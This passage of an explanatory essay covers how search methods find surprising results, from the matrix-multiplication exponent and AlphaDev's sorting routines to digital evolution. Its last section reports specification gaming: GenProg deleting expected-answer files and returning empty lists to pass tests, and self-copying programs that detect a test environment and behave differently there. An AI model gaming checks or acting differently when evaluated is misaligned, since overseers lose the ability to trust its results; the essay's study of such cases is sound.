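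Progress on the exponent had meanwhile almost stopped. For more than three decades, the records came from refinements of Strassen's *laser method*. The method starts from an identity, usually one found by Coppersmith and Winograd, that computes many overlapping matrix products with few multiplications. It combines many copies of this identity, then sets some variables to zero so that the remaining products no longer overlap. Choosing what to keep is an optimisation problem with very many parameters.

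*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Alman, Vassilevska Williams and others, August 2026) lowered the upper bound on the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. People designed the method and stated the optimisation problem, and AlphaEvolve helped design a better program for solving it. Ignoring constant factors, the new bound saves about 0.2% of the operations for matrices with a million rows.

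| Date | Upper bound on ω | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 | Strassen's seven products |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | Coppersmith and Winograd |
| 2020 | 2.37286 | Laser method, refined |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | Laser method, refined further |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | Same method, with AlphaEvolve's help on the optimisation |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | OpenAI, for complex numbers |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI |

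From 1990 to August 2026 the bound fell by 0.0043. By October it had fallen another 0.121, about 28 times as much. The new proofs came from an unreleased internal model, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI's 6 October list of the results in theoretical computer science and related fields.

The October proof saves multiplications by using polynomials, expressions such as 3 + 2z + 5z². Multiplying two polynomials with a and b coefficients takes ab multiplications by the schoolbook method. But the answer has only a + b − 1 coefficients, so you can evaluate both polynomials at a + b − 1 points, multiply the two values at each point, and reconstruct the answer from those a + b − 1 products. The aim is to turn polynomial products computed this way into matrix products.

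Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, generalised the central construction into a form that is easy to follow. Suppose you want to multiply one polynomial A by each of the polynomials P₁ to P₍c+1₎, where c is some large number. Instead, multiply A by the c differences Eⱼ = Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁. Multiplying by z shifts every coefficient along by one place. Now shift each result by one place more than the last and add them all up:

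AE₁ + zAE₂ + … + zᶜ⁻¹AE₍c₎ = AP₁ − zᶜAP₍c+1₎

The terms in between cancel. If c is large enough, AP₁ sits entirely in the low positions and the last term entirely in the high ones, so you can read off AP₁ and then work out the other products one by one. This gives c + 1 products with the computation needed for c.

This alone saves nothing overall, because each Eⱼ is one coefficient longer than the polynomials it came from. The gain comes from the gap of zeros between the low and high positions. By adding a tiny multiple of one more polynomial to the inputs, you can compute part of another product and have it land in the gap. Now c multiplications give c + 2 products. After repeating this in many variables and converting the result into an identity like Strassen's, Pass obtains methods with exponents arbitrarily close to

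(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

The 3 reflects how much longer the inputs get, and the 2 reflects how many extra products result. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

| c | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.691 |
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |

At c = 10, this is already lower than any bound the laser method had achieved. Pass describes the constant factors as enormous, so nobody will run these algorithms.

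### How new the ideas were

Specialists treated the proof as a real advance. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, credit it with new ideas, and they rewrote it so that it works in every *field* (a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide). *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) gives another simplified version, using a tool that Coppersmith and Winograd introduced in 1990. OpenAI's proof showed that fast algorithms exist but did not construct one. By the end of October both Pass and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, had supplied explicit ones.

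Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, tried to separate new ideas from old ones in 38 of OpenAI's results. Most parts of the 13-page matrix proof are familiar. Interpolation, Strassen's theory for comparing arrays of this kind, and a counting technique from information theory had been used for decades. The overall approach also resembles the one Alman and Li used for different bounds in a 2026 paper, which OpenAI's paper doesn't cite.

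Xie found no precedent for the step in OpenAI's proof that deals with overlapping products. A construction that uses few multiplications tends to produce many products with a common factor, such as A×B₁ and A×B₂, while a bound on ω needs products that have nothing in common. The laser method throws away most of the products until the rest are independent. OpenAI's proof keeps them all, which adds a fivefold overhead that becomes negligible as the matrices grow. Xie's verdicts are provisional because they rest on an AI model's reading of each proof and a limited literature search, but on this step they agree with *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, which also singles it out as central.

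The proof was previously unrecorded and surprising, yet people could follow it within weeks because they already knew most of its parts. It is also weak evidence about search power, because AlphaEvolve's August contribution tuned numbers inside a method that people had chosen, while OpenAI's model could choose the method. The laser method's bounds on the exponent had barely improved since 1990, so anyone watching that method alone might reasonably have decided that the exponent was close to its limit.

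### What the lower bound rules out

Many researchers expected the true limit to be 2. Chris Umans, who works on the problem, told Quanta Magazine (2021), "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful." Amanov and colleagues showed in October that the ingredients of the new proof could not give an exponent below 9/4, however they were combined. This bound applies to only one method, and the laser method's long stagnation shows that we can infer little about other methods from such limits.

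On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no algorithm can achieve an exponent below 9/4, so ω is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. If an algorithm did beat 9/4, one could use it to repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network, built to check whether all the words in a list are different. The network would eventually be smaller than a separate theorem allows, so no such algorithm exists.

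OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 5 December 2026) reports that Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof from scratch and that two separate checking programs accepted it.

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson had doubted his colleagues' confidence that the exponent was 2, but only because he saw no strong argument either way. He was shocked more by a proof of any lower bound above 2 than by the value itself. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected such a proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field. Earlier lower bounds had shown only that the task needs at least a constant times n² multiplications, such as 2.5n², which is compatible with an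 exponent of 2.

The theorem means that neither more computing nor new ideas can lower the exponent any further, even to 2.24, because the proof covers every algorithm that works by arithmetic on the entries. Search may still find new algorithms with the same exponent. It may also find faster ways to solve problems that people now solve by multiplying matrices, if those ways avoid the multiplication.

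The theorem has very little bearing on small matrices. OpenAI's paper also gives a bound for each size, at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For 4-by-4 matrices that comes to 12, while the best methods that work on blocks take 48, so the bound does not help settle the 4-by-4 case. It exceeds the older bound of 2.5n² only for matrices with more than 625 rows. For two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices, Strassen's method takes about 97 billion multiplications, roughly 300 times the new minimum of 319 million. In 2025 Kauers and Wood wrote that the best possible count was unknown for almost every specific size, and a proof about the exponent cannot determine it.

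## Sorting: what AlphaDev found and what exhaustive search found after it

Sorting three or four numbers is a much smaller problem than multiplying matrices. Researchers have found the provably shortest programs of a certain kind for it, so this case shows what extra search power does when no shorter program of that kind is possible.

### Sorting a few numbers

A program that sorts a million numbers usually splits the list repeatedly into smaller pieces, then sorts each of the smallest pieces with a special routine for three, four or five numbers. Computers run these routines trillions of times a day, so programmers try to make them as short and fast as possible.

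A processor keeps the numbers it is working on in a few storage slots called registers. Four kinds of instruction are enough to sort them: copy a value, compare two values, copy only if the comparison came out "less", and copy only if it came out "greater". The conditional copies let a program avoid *branches*, points where it jumps to different instructions depending on a result. A processor predicts which way a branch will go and starts running those instructions before the result is known. When the numbers are in random order, the prediction is often wrong and that work is wasted.

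The standard human design is a *sorting network*, a fixed series of steps that each compare two numbers and swap them if they are in the wrong order. Each step takes four instructions, and each number takes one more to load from memory and one to store back. Sorting three numbers therefore takes three steps and 18 instructions, sorting four takes five steps and 28 instructions, and sorting five takes nine steps and 46 instructions.

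### AlphaDev

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi et al., 2023) introduced AlphaDev, a DeepMind program that writes such routines. Like AlphaTensor, it treats the problem as a single-player game and plays it with AlphaZero's method. Each move adds one instruction to the routine. The evaluator then runs the routine on test inputs, rewards correctly placed numbers, and penalises either length or measured running time. AlphaDev started without any human-written programs, and training took at most two days.

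| Routine | AlphaDev's instructions | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 numbers | 17 | 18 |
| Exactly 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly 5 numbers | 42 | 46 |
| Up to 3 numbers | 21 | 33 |
| Up to 4 numbers | 37 | 66 |
| Up to 5 numbers | 63 | 115 |

The large savings in the bottom half come from reusing code. The human benchmark checks how many numbers there are and runs a separate network for each case. If there are more than two, AlphaDev's routine for up to four numbers sorts the first three, then checks for a fourth and inserts any it finds into the sorted three. Programmers have long known how to insert a number into a sorted list, but the benchmark did not do so here.

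### The swap move

The saving for exactly three numbers comes from a shortcut that Mankowitz and colleagues call the *swap move*. *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (Justine, 2023), a blog post by the developer of a C library, gives a working version. In the pseudocode below, registers a, b and c start with the three numbers, and a, mid and c end with them in order. Each "if" uses the result of the latest comparison.

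```
 1  lo = b
 2  compare c with b
 3  if c < b:     lo = c
 4  if c < b:     c = b
 5  mid = a
 6  compare c with a
 7  if c < a:     mid = c
 8  if c < a:     c = a
 9  a = mid                  <- the swap move removes this line
10  compare mid with lo
11  if mid >= lo: a = lo
12  if mid < lo:  mid = lo
```

After line 4, lo holds the smaller of the original b and c, and c holds the larger. After line 8, c holds the largest of all three numbers, and mid holds the original a or the larger of the original b and c, whichever is smaller. The program still has to put lo and mid in order.

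Line 9 never affects the result. If mid is at least as large as lo, line 11 overwrites whatever line 9 wrote to a. If mid is smaller than lo, mid must be the original a, because the larger of b and c cannot be smaller than lo. Register a already holds that number, so line 9 would only copy it onto itself.

AlphaDev also found a *copy move*, which saves an instruction in a routine that sorts eight numbers. The original computes the smallest of A, C and D, but earlier comparisons guarantee that D is at least as large as the smaller of A and C, so the program can ignore D.

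Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, compared these shortcuts to move 37 because leaving out the step looks like a mistake. The swap move is much less surprising than move 37. With the instructions arranged as above, anyone who deleted them one at a time and reran the tests would have found it within 18 attempts. An engineer who reviewed the code wrote in an online discussion that AlphaDev had found no completely new approach, although it had produced programs that people find hard to understand.

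### What the speed-ups measure

DeepMind rewrote AlphaDev's routines in C++ and contributed them to libc++, a widely used standard library. Mankowitz and colleagues reported that the change improved the library's sorting by up to 70% for sequences of five numbers and about 1.7% for sequences of more than 250,000.

The 70% is a reduction in time. On an Intel processor, the benchmark for five whole numbers fell from 6.79 to 1.98 nanoseconds. The 1.7% comes from an ARM processor. For the same type of number, Mankowitz and colleagues measured a gain of 1% on the Intel processor and no significant difference on an AMD one. For numbers with a fractional part, sorting long sequences took 1.2% longer on the Intel processor. The gains shrink with length because a long sort spends most of its time splitting the list, which the new routines do not affect.

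Most of the gain on short sequences came from removing branches, which the old library code had used. The clearest evidence is the four-number routine, which is as long as the human network and, in Justine's translation, consists of five ordinary compare-and-swap steps. It contains no new shortcut, yet it cut the time to sort four whole numbers by between 57% and 70%. Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues had already shown in *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015) that branch-free networks speed up general sorting programs.

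AlphaDev's advantage over the human networks was smaller. Its routines for sorting up to three, four and five numbers took 4% to 6% less time. Branch-free routines don't speed up every program. When Justine replaced them with a simple insertion sort in a small sorting function, the function sped up from 255 to 275 megabytes per second.

### Trying every program

Mankowitz and colleagues stated that no program for sorting three numbers has fewer than 17 instructions. They had checked this by brute force, covering about 10^32 programs in more than three days. They considered the same check infeasible for four numbers.

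*Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) describes a search that builds programs one instruction at a time and records what each unfinished program does to every ordering of the input. If two unfinished programs leave the registers in the same state for every ordering, the search keeps only one. It also drops any program that has overwritten the last copy of an input number, or that has too few instructions left to finish sorting.

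The exhaustive search left out loads and stores, which shortens AlphaDev's program for three numbers from 17 instructions to 11 and its program for four from 28 to 20. The search confirmed that 11 is the minimum for three numbers and found 5,602 programs of that length. For four numbers, it spent two weeks checking the programs with 19 instructions and found none that worked. The minimum is therefore 20, the same as the human network's length, so AlphaDev could not have found a shorter program.

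Finding one good program took far less computing than proving that no shorter one exists.

| Numbers | Possible programs of the best known length | AlphaDev | Ullrich and Hack's fastest search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 10^20 | 6 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | about 10^40 | 30 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| 5 | about 10^71 | about 17.5 hours | 11 minutes |

AlphaDev's training used up to 16 cores of Google's AI chips, plus up to 512 copies of the program playing games on other chips. Ullrich and Hack used what they describe as a standard notebook. The comparison favours them somewhat, because they designed their shortcuts for sorting and already knew AlphaDev's results. Their fastest setting also discards unfinished programs that look unpromising, which left only 222 of the 5,602 solutions for three numbers.

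Mankowitz and colleagues had also tried a search that makes random changes to a program and usually keeps the improvements. Starting from nothing, it never found a correct routine, although it tried vastly more programs than AlphaDev. When it started from a human sorting network, it matched AlphaDev's length for three, four and five numbers. Three different kinds of search therefore reached the same minimum length for three numbers, which a stronger search could not improve on.

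A stronger search can still return more programs that tie for the best. Nearly all of the 5,602 programs were presumably unrecorded, but they use only 23 combinations of instructions, and many differ only in instruction order or register names. For four numbers, Ullrich and Hack found more than 2.2 million programs of the minimum length, which use only 63 combinations.

On random inputs, the fastest of the 5,602 programs tied for shortest took 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest 10.9. AlphaDev's program took 6.7 and ranked 1,494th among all the programs tested, behind a plain C++ version that took 6.6. AlphaDev's three-number routine was already as short as possible, but the fastest one of the same length took about 13% less time.

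For five numbers, the minimum is still unknown. Ullrich and Hack give about 33 instructions as the best length, but AlphaDev's 42-instruction program has 32 besides its ten loads and stores. The program probably saves an instruction by loading one number late and storing a result early, which frees registers. Ullrich and Hack's programs keep every number in a register throughout, so their proof for four numbers does not cover programs that load late or store early.

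### Shorter programs with other instructions

*Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives two counterexamples to the claim that no program for sorting three numbers is shorter than 17 instructions. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop. The other has 15 instructions and no branches. It combines the results of three comparisons into one code, looks it up in a small table, and writes each number directly to the position the table gives.

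Neri also wrote a simple C++ routine that ran 6% to 29% faster than AlphaDev's in every test, and thought someone had very likely written it before. Ullrich and Hack confirmed that the brute-force proof still holds for the few kinds of instruction AlphaDev could use, a condition Mankowitz and colleagues had not stated.

A wider choice of instructions helps even more. *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023), a technical report from the software company mimicry, describes routines that use instructions acting on several numbers at once. Its routine for sorting three numbers has nine instructions, and its routine for four has 12, compared with AlphaDev's 28. The four-number routine took an average of 1.09 nanoseconds across four processors, while AlphaDev's took 2.62.

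Engineers at mimicry chose the approach and used a search tool to find some of the steps. They suspect that AlphaDev could have found similar routines if its game had included the instructions they used. Exhaustively searching one set of instructions had therefore revealed little about what was possible with a larger set.

### Testing every ordering

Routines built only from copies and comparisons respond to the order of the numbers, not their size, so they treat 3, 1, 2 exactly as they treat 900, −5, 17. Counting ties, three numbers have 13 possible orderings, four have 75, and five have 541. AlphaDev's evaluator ran each candidate on all of them, so a program that passed was certain to sort every possible input. The swap move was new, but its correctness was never untested in the sense defined at the start. Speed, however, depends on the processor and the data, and nobody can measure every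 combination.

The test has to be truly complete. This program for two numbers, x and y, uses a spare register s that starts at 0:

```
compare x with y
if x < y: s = x
if x > y: s = y
if x > y: y = x
x = s
```

It sorts any two different numbers correctly, but turns 5, 5 into 0, 5. Ullrich and Hack tested only orderings of different numbers, reasoning that the order of equal numbers doesn't matter. Their lower bounds still hold, since every fully correct program would also pass this easier test, but some of the 5,602 programs might fail on ties.

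Mankowitz and colleagues found a similar problem with testing programs only on zeros and ones. For ordinary sorting networks, a theorem called the *zero-one principle* guarantees that a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort any list. The principle does not hold for programs with separate compare and copy instructions. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of four zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. It is two instructions shorter than the best correct program, so a search that used only the zero-one test and rewarded short programs would have ranked the faulty one higher. Ullrich and Hack saw the same problem when they gave another search method only some of the orderings of four numbers, and it soon produced programs that were all wrong.

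Mankowitz and colleagues then proved that the zero-one test is safe if programs use conditional copies only in certain ways. This cut the number of tests for eight numbers from 545,835 to 256. AlphaDev then saved three, two and one instructions on routines for six, seven and eight numbers, respectively.

A sorting network can be tested completely even when there are too many possible networks to search exhaustively. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI research agent that tried to improve the best known network for 31 inputs, which has 180 compare-and-swap steps. The agent could test a network completely in 8 to 15 seconds by running it on all 2.1 billion lists of 31 zeros and ones. It found no improvement, but it searched only close to the existing record. The minimum is unknown and could be anywhere from 141 to 180 steps.

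Researchers are still improving networks of this size. *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels* (2025) lowered the record for 27 and 28 inputs from 14 layers to 13, where a layer is a group of steps that can run at the same time. As in the recent work on 5-by-5 matrices, the search succeeded by considering only symmetric designs.

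## Digital evolution: surprising organisms, robots and circuits

AlphaDev's evaluator could test a sorting routine on every possible ordering of its inputs, but nobody can test a walking robot or an electronic circuit that exhaustively. Their evaluator is usually a short trial in a simulator or a laboratory, and a bad design can score well in it. Researchers in digital evolution have run searches against such evaluators since at least 1990, and many of the results were not what they intended.

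An *evolutionary algorithm* works in a loop:

1. Generate a population of random candidates. A string of numbers or instructions, the genome, describes each one.
2. Score every candidate.
3. Pick parents, giving higher-scoring candidates more offspring.
4. Copy the parents' genomes with a few random changes, often after splicing two of them together. The copies form the next population.
5. Return to step 2.

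Some systems have no explicit score. Their candidates are programs that copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time, and the most successful copiers become common.

Each generation of an evolutionary search is a weak search. Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* describes a run that designed an electronic circuit using 50 candidates per generation for 5,000 generations. The best candidate was expected to have twice as many offspring as the middle one, which is like drawing two candidates at random and keeping the better. By the best-of-n formula, that moves the population at most 0.28 bits per generation. Drawing 250,000 candidates at random and keeping the best could move at most 16.5 bits. Evolution can go much further because every generation starts from the previous winners, and 5,000 steps of 0.28 bits would add up to 1,400 bits. The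 real distance was probably much smaller, since mutations undo some of the gains and the candidates soon become near-copies of one another, which leaves little to select between.

Most runs also start without human examples, so their prior is whatever random genomes tend to produce. That may be very different from what an engineer would think of first, and a design that surprises the engineer can be one of the easiest for the search to reach.

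### Scoring well by falling over

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from the people who ran the experiments. One of the best known is from 1994, when Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with a small neural network driving the joints. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. When a rigid ten-metre tower topples, its midpoint moves about five metres, an average of half a metre per second over the ten seconds. Some creatures added a somersault to get further. Sims solved the problem by letting every creature collapse before he started measuring.

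Peter Krcah had similar trouble evolving creatures that jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but sometimes it produced a tall tower that scored well without moving, because its centre of gravity was already high. He then scored creatures by the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, which a motionless tower can't raise. Some of the new creatures scored almost ten times as high. They had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot, the block being measured, high into the air.

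GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scores each repair by the number of tests the repaired program passes. For a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared the output with files containing the right answers. After several generations, one candidate deleted the files, and the comparison then gave every candidate a perfect score. When researchers limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time.

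Charles Ofria was studying self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from getting faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, ran the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise, because the test environment always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Some programs still got through by performing the tasks that sped them up only some of the time. One that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test and copying itself faster afterwards. Ofria stopped the rise by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

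Ofria ran the same kind of search against three evaluators, and it found a different exploit in each of the first two. Patching a score may not stop exploits at once, but it can eventually. After Sims fixed his scores and simulator, his system produced many legitimate ways of moving.

### Energy from a simulator's mistakes

Sims also evolved swimmers. His simulator used Euler's method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each short time step. The error is negligible for slow movement, but for a weight bouncing on an ideal spring, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)², where ω is how fast the weight oscillates and Δt is the length of the step. Oscillating ten times as fast therefore gives a hundred times the spurious gain. Some of Sims's creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. Others knocked two corners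 of their own bodies together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air.

A later simulator for soft-bodied robots saved computing time by taking longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The search produced creatures with only a few cells. Their time steps were so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator registered the contact, and the force that corrected the error pushed them back up. This happened repeatedly, making the creatures vibrate quickly across the floor. The researchers increased the damping, set a minimum size and changed how the time step was calculated.

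In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately. They applied forces so large that the computer sometimes could not store the value and recorded zero instead, which the simulator treated as a perfectly gentle landing.

### Valid designs that people had not considered

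Other surprising solutions did what the researchers wanted. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built small robots with two wheels and two light sensors, and evolved the strength of the connections between sensors and wheels so that the robots would drive towards a light. In the textbook solution, each sensor drives the opposite wheel, which steers the robot to the light. Many of the evolved robots instead spun towards it in loops, and some reversed into it. Spinning still worked at higher motor speeds and tolerated differences between individual robots, and the robots got stuck in corners less often, although it looked wasteful.

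Watson and Ficici found that a very large share of the possible connection strengths produce spinning, while the textbook behaviour needs a delicate balance and occupies a tiny share. People who had read the textbook would have thought spinning improbable, but the search was likely to come across it by chance, so its discovery is poor evidence that the search was strong.

A team working on a six-legged robot was similarly surprised by MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best design it finds in each of many categories instead of a single overall winner. The team wanted to collect many ways of walking, so that a damaged robot could quickly find one that still worked, and defined the categories by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The researchers assumed that the category in which no foot ever touched the ground would stay empty, but MAP-Elites found a way for the robot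 to flip onto its back and walk on its elbows.

Some evolved strategies were new in computers but familiar to biologists. Tom Ray's Tierra (1990) was a system of short programs that copied themselves, with occasional errors. Ray thought he might have to tinker with it for years, but complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing. A Tierra program finds its next piece of code by looking for a matching pattern of instructions, and the match may lie in a neighbouring program. Some programs lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead, so they were shorter and quicker to copy. Ray called this parasitism. Other programs evolved patterns that the parasites could not match, and *hyper-parasites* took over a parasite's processor time to copy themselves.

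Richard Lenski and colleagues ran many populations in Avida, another world of self-copying programs, to see whether they would evolve a function that tests whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. About half did, each with a different solution of between 17 and 43 instructions. In several cases the path to the solution included harmful mutations, two of which halved the organism's fitness. A search that accepted only improvements would not have followed those paths.

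### Circuits that worked where they had evolved

The search ran in software in all these cases except the light-seeking robots. Thompson ran it on a physical chip called a *field-programmable gate array*, a grid of small logic cells. The contents of the chip's memory determine what each cell does and which neighbours it connects to. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

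The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock or a timing component, but Thompson allowed neither. The chip's cells react within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, and many people thought the task was impossible. Thompson loaded each candidate circuit onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones, and scored it on the difference between its average output voltages for the two pitches.

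The best of the first 50 random circuits output a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that Thompson said "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The output looked right at generation 3,500, apart from rare spikes that disappeared by about generation 4,100. Roughly 1,000 further generations brought no visible change. This is a small piece of evidence on run length, since the search levelled off because the circuit already met the scoring criterion. The run took two to three weeks.

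Thompson held cells' outputs constant to find out which cells the circuit needed. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered, and a few of those had no connected path to the circuit's output. Holding most of these unconnected cells constant caused minor faults, such as stray pulses or a short delay, but doing so to one of them degraded the circuit severely. That cell's own output was unused, though two working connections passed through the cell. Thompson suspected that the unconnected cells affected the circuit through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

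A logic cell is physically an amplifier whose output usually saturates high or low. Digital designers treat it as an on/off switch and follow rules that keep this simplification accurate. Thompson's score measured only the output voltage, so nothing restricted the search to circuits that follow those rules.

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a similar experiment with ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. The goal was a 25 kHz oscillator built without capacitors, which normally supply the timing. When the score rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation, random circuits almost never began to oscillate. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of any output, even noise.

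Ten of 20 runs produced true oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored highly by amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly, but the radio signals were steady enough for the length of each test, which was only two thousandths of a second. Retellings of the evolved radio often leave out the ten runs that produced the oscillators Layzell wanted.

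The maker of Thompson's chip later discontinued it, which stopped this line of work for years. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, revived the work on a modern chip. They evolved a population of 50 circuits for 100 generations to produce pulses at a chosen frequency, then tested the best circuit elsewhere. The table combines the results of all three experiments.

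| Circuit | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tone detector | Another region of the same chip | Score fell by about 7% |
| Tone detector | Chip at 43 °C instead of 31 °C | Output for the high tone no longer steady |
| Tone detector | Chip at 23.5 °C | Output for the low tone no longer steady |
| 25 kHz oscillator | Transistors replaced with the same model | Frequency changed by up to 30% |
| 25 kHz oscillators, some runs | A nearby soldering iron unplugged | Oscillation stopped until the circuit was reloaded |
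| Modern oscillator | Two other chips of the same model | No output |
| Modern oscillator | A third chip of the same model | A completely different frequency, about 30 kHz |
| Modern oscillator | Chip heated to 62 °C | Frequency rose by several orders of magnitude, then output stopped |
| Modern oscillator | Chip cooled to 7 °C | No output for several minutes, until the chip warmed up |

Chips of the same model always differ slightly. Whitley and colleagues loaded a hand-designed oscillator onto four of them, and its frequency ranged from 9.4 to 9.9 MHz, a spread of about 6%. The evolved circuit failed completely on two chips because it depended on details that vary from chip to chip, which conventional designs are meant to tolerate.

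Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range that had occurred during evolution, and outside that range its output wavered for a small fraction of the time. Lehman and colleagues overstate its fragility when they write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. It also distinguished tones it had never been scored on, giving a steady 5 volts for everything above 4.5 kHz and 0 volts for everything below 1.6 kHz. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the chip, one member was already within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He proposed scoring every candidate on about ten chips, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would no longer score best.

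### Stories without a denominator

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists, received 90 and chose 32. Dharna and colleagues, whose accounts of Go, poker and Diplomacy appear above, compiled a sequel in August 2026 that covers machine learning more broadly. Of its 26 accounts, 16 are newly documented and the rest come from public descriptions.

Both groups set out to collect surprises, so their collections cannot show how common surprises are. A field that had run a thousand experiments and one that had run a million could both send in 90 good stories. Publishing habits also hide some surprises, because researchers usually fix a bug, rerun the experiment and report only the final version. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers on how often their results surprise them. Such a survey would not show whether surprises become more frequent as search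 gets stronger. That would require running the same task at several levels of search power.

How surprising a result is also depends on what the observer knows. In one account from Dharna and colleagues, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled simulated optics experiments from standard laboratory parts. It could make two pairs of entangled photons, and since each pair could be correlated in three ways, he assumed that the maximum was 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement. The program found a setup with ten. It had arranged the parts so that either crystal could have produced all the photons, and the choice of crystal supplied the extra possibility. The technique came from a well-known experiment of the early 1990s that Krenn had not heard of, but its use for complex entanglement was new, and he and his colleagues went on to generalise it by hand. The result did not depend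 on a loophole, since the simulator modelled the physics correctly.

### Loose scores, rewards for novelty and stronger search

Lehman and colleagues think the most common source of surprise in digital evolution is a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. Their stories also suggest that little search is needed to find such a gap. Feldt's controllers failed almost at once, and falling over is about the simplest thing a tall creature can do, so in these cases a stronger search would only have found the same gap sooner.

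A search can also look for novelty directly. *Novelty search* ignores the objective and selects whichever candidates differ most from what came before, because the intermediate steps towards a good design may score badly, as the harmful mutations in Avida did. Kenneth Stanley got the idea while using Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by choosing which ones reproduce. He was evolving an alien face when its eyes moved down and began to look like the wheels of a car. A few steps later he had a picture of a car, which he had not been trying to make. He later developed the method with Joel Lehman.

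Sumeet Batra and colleagues used this idea in a method for training simulated robots, and searched for many ways a two-legged robot could move. Trials of this task normally end when the robot's body drops below a certain height. When the team removed that rule, the robot immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, its feet hardly ever touching the ground. Because the team changed the rules as well as rewarding variety, the result does not isolate the effect of the novelty reward. The rule change was essential, though, because the fall would have ended a standard trial.

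A reward for novelty can be too loose. Peter Whidden trained a program to play the video game *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for every screen that differed enough from those it had already seen. It soon left the first room but then stayed in the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing screens that were new only in the sense that it had not seen them before. When Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, the program explored the rest of the map.

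The best evidence that stronger search matters comes from two other accounts. In one, Bowen Baker and colleagues trained teams of simulated players to play hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to block doorways with boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over walls. After several more rounds of adaptation, the seekers began to ride on top of boxes by exploiting a bug in how the simulator handled forces. The bug had been there from the beginning, but the seekers had little use for it until the hiders learned to build shelters and lock the ramps.

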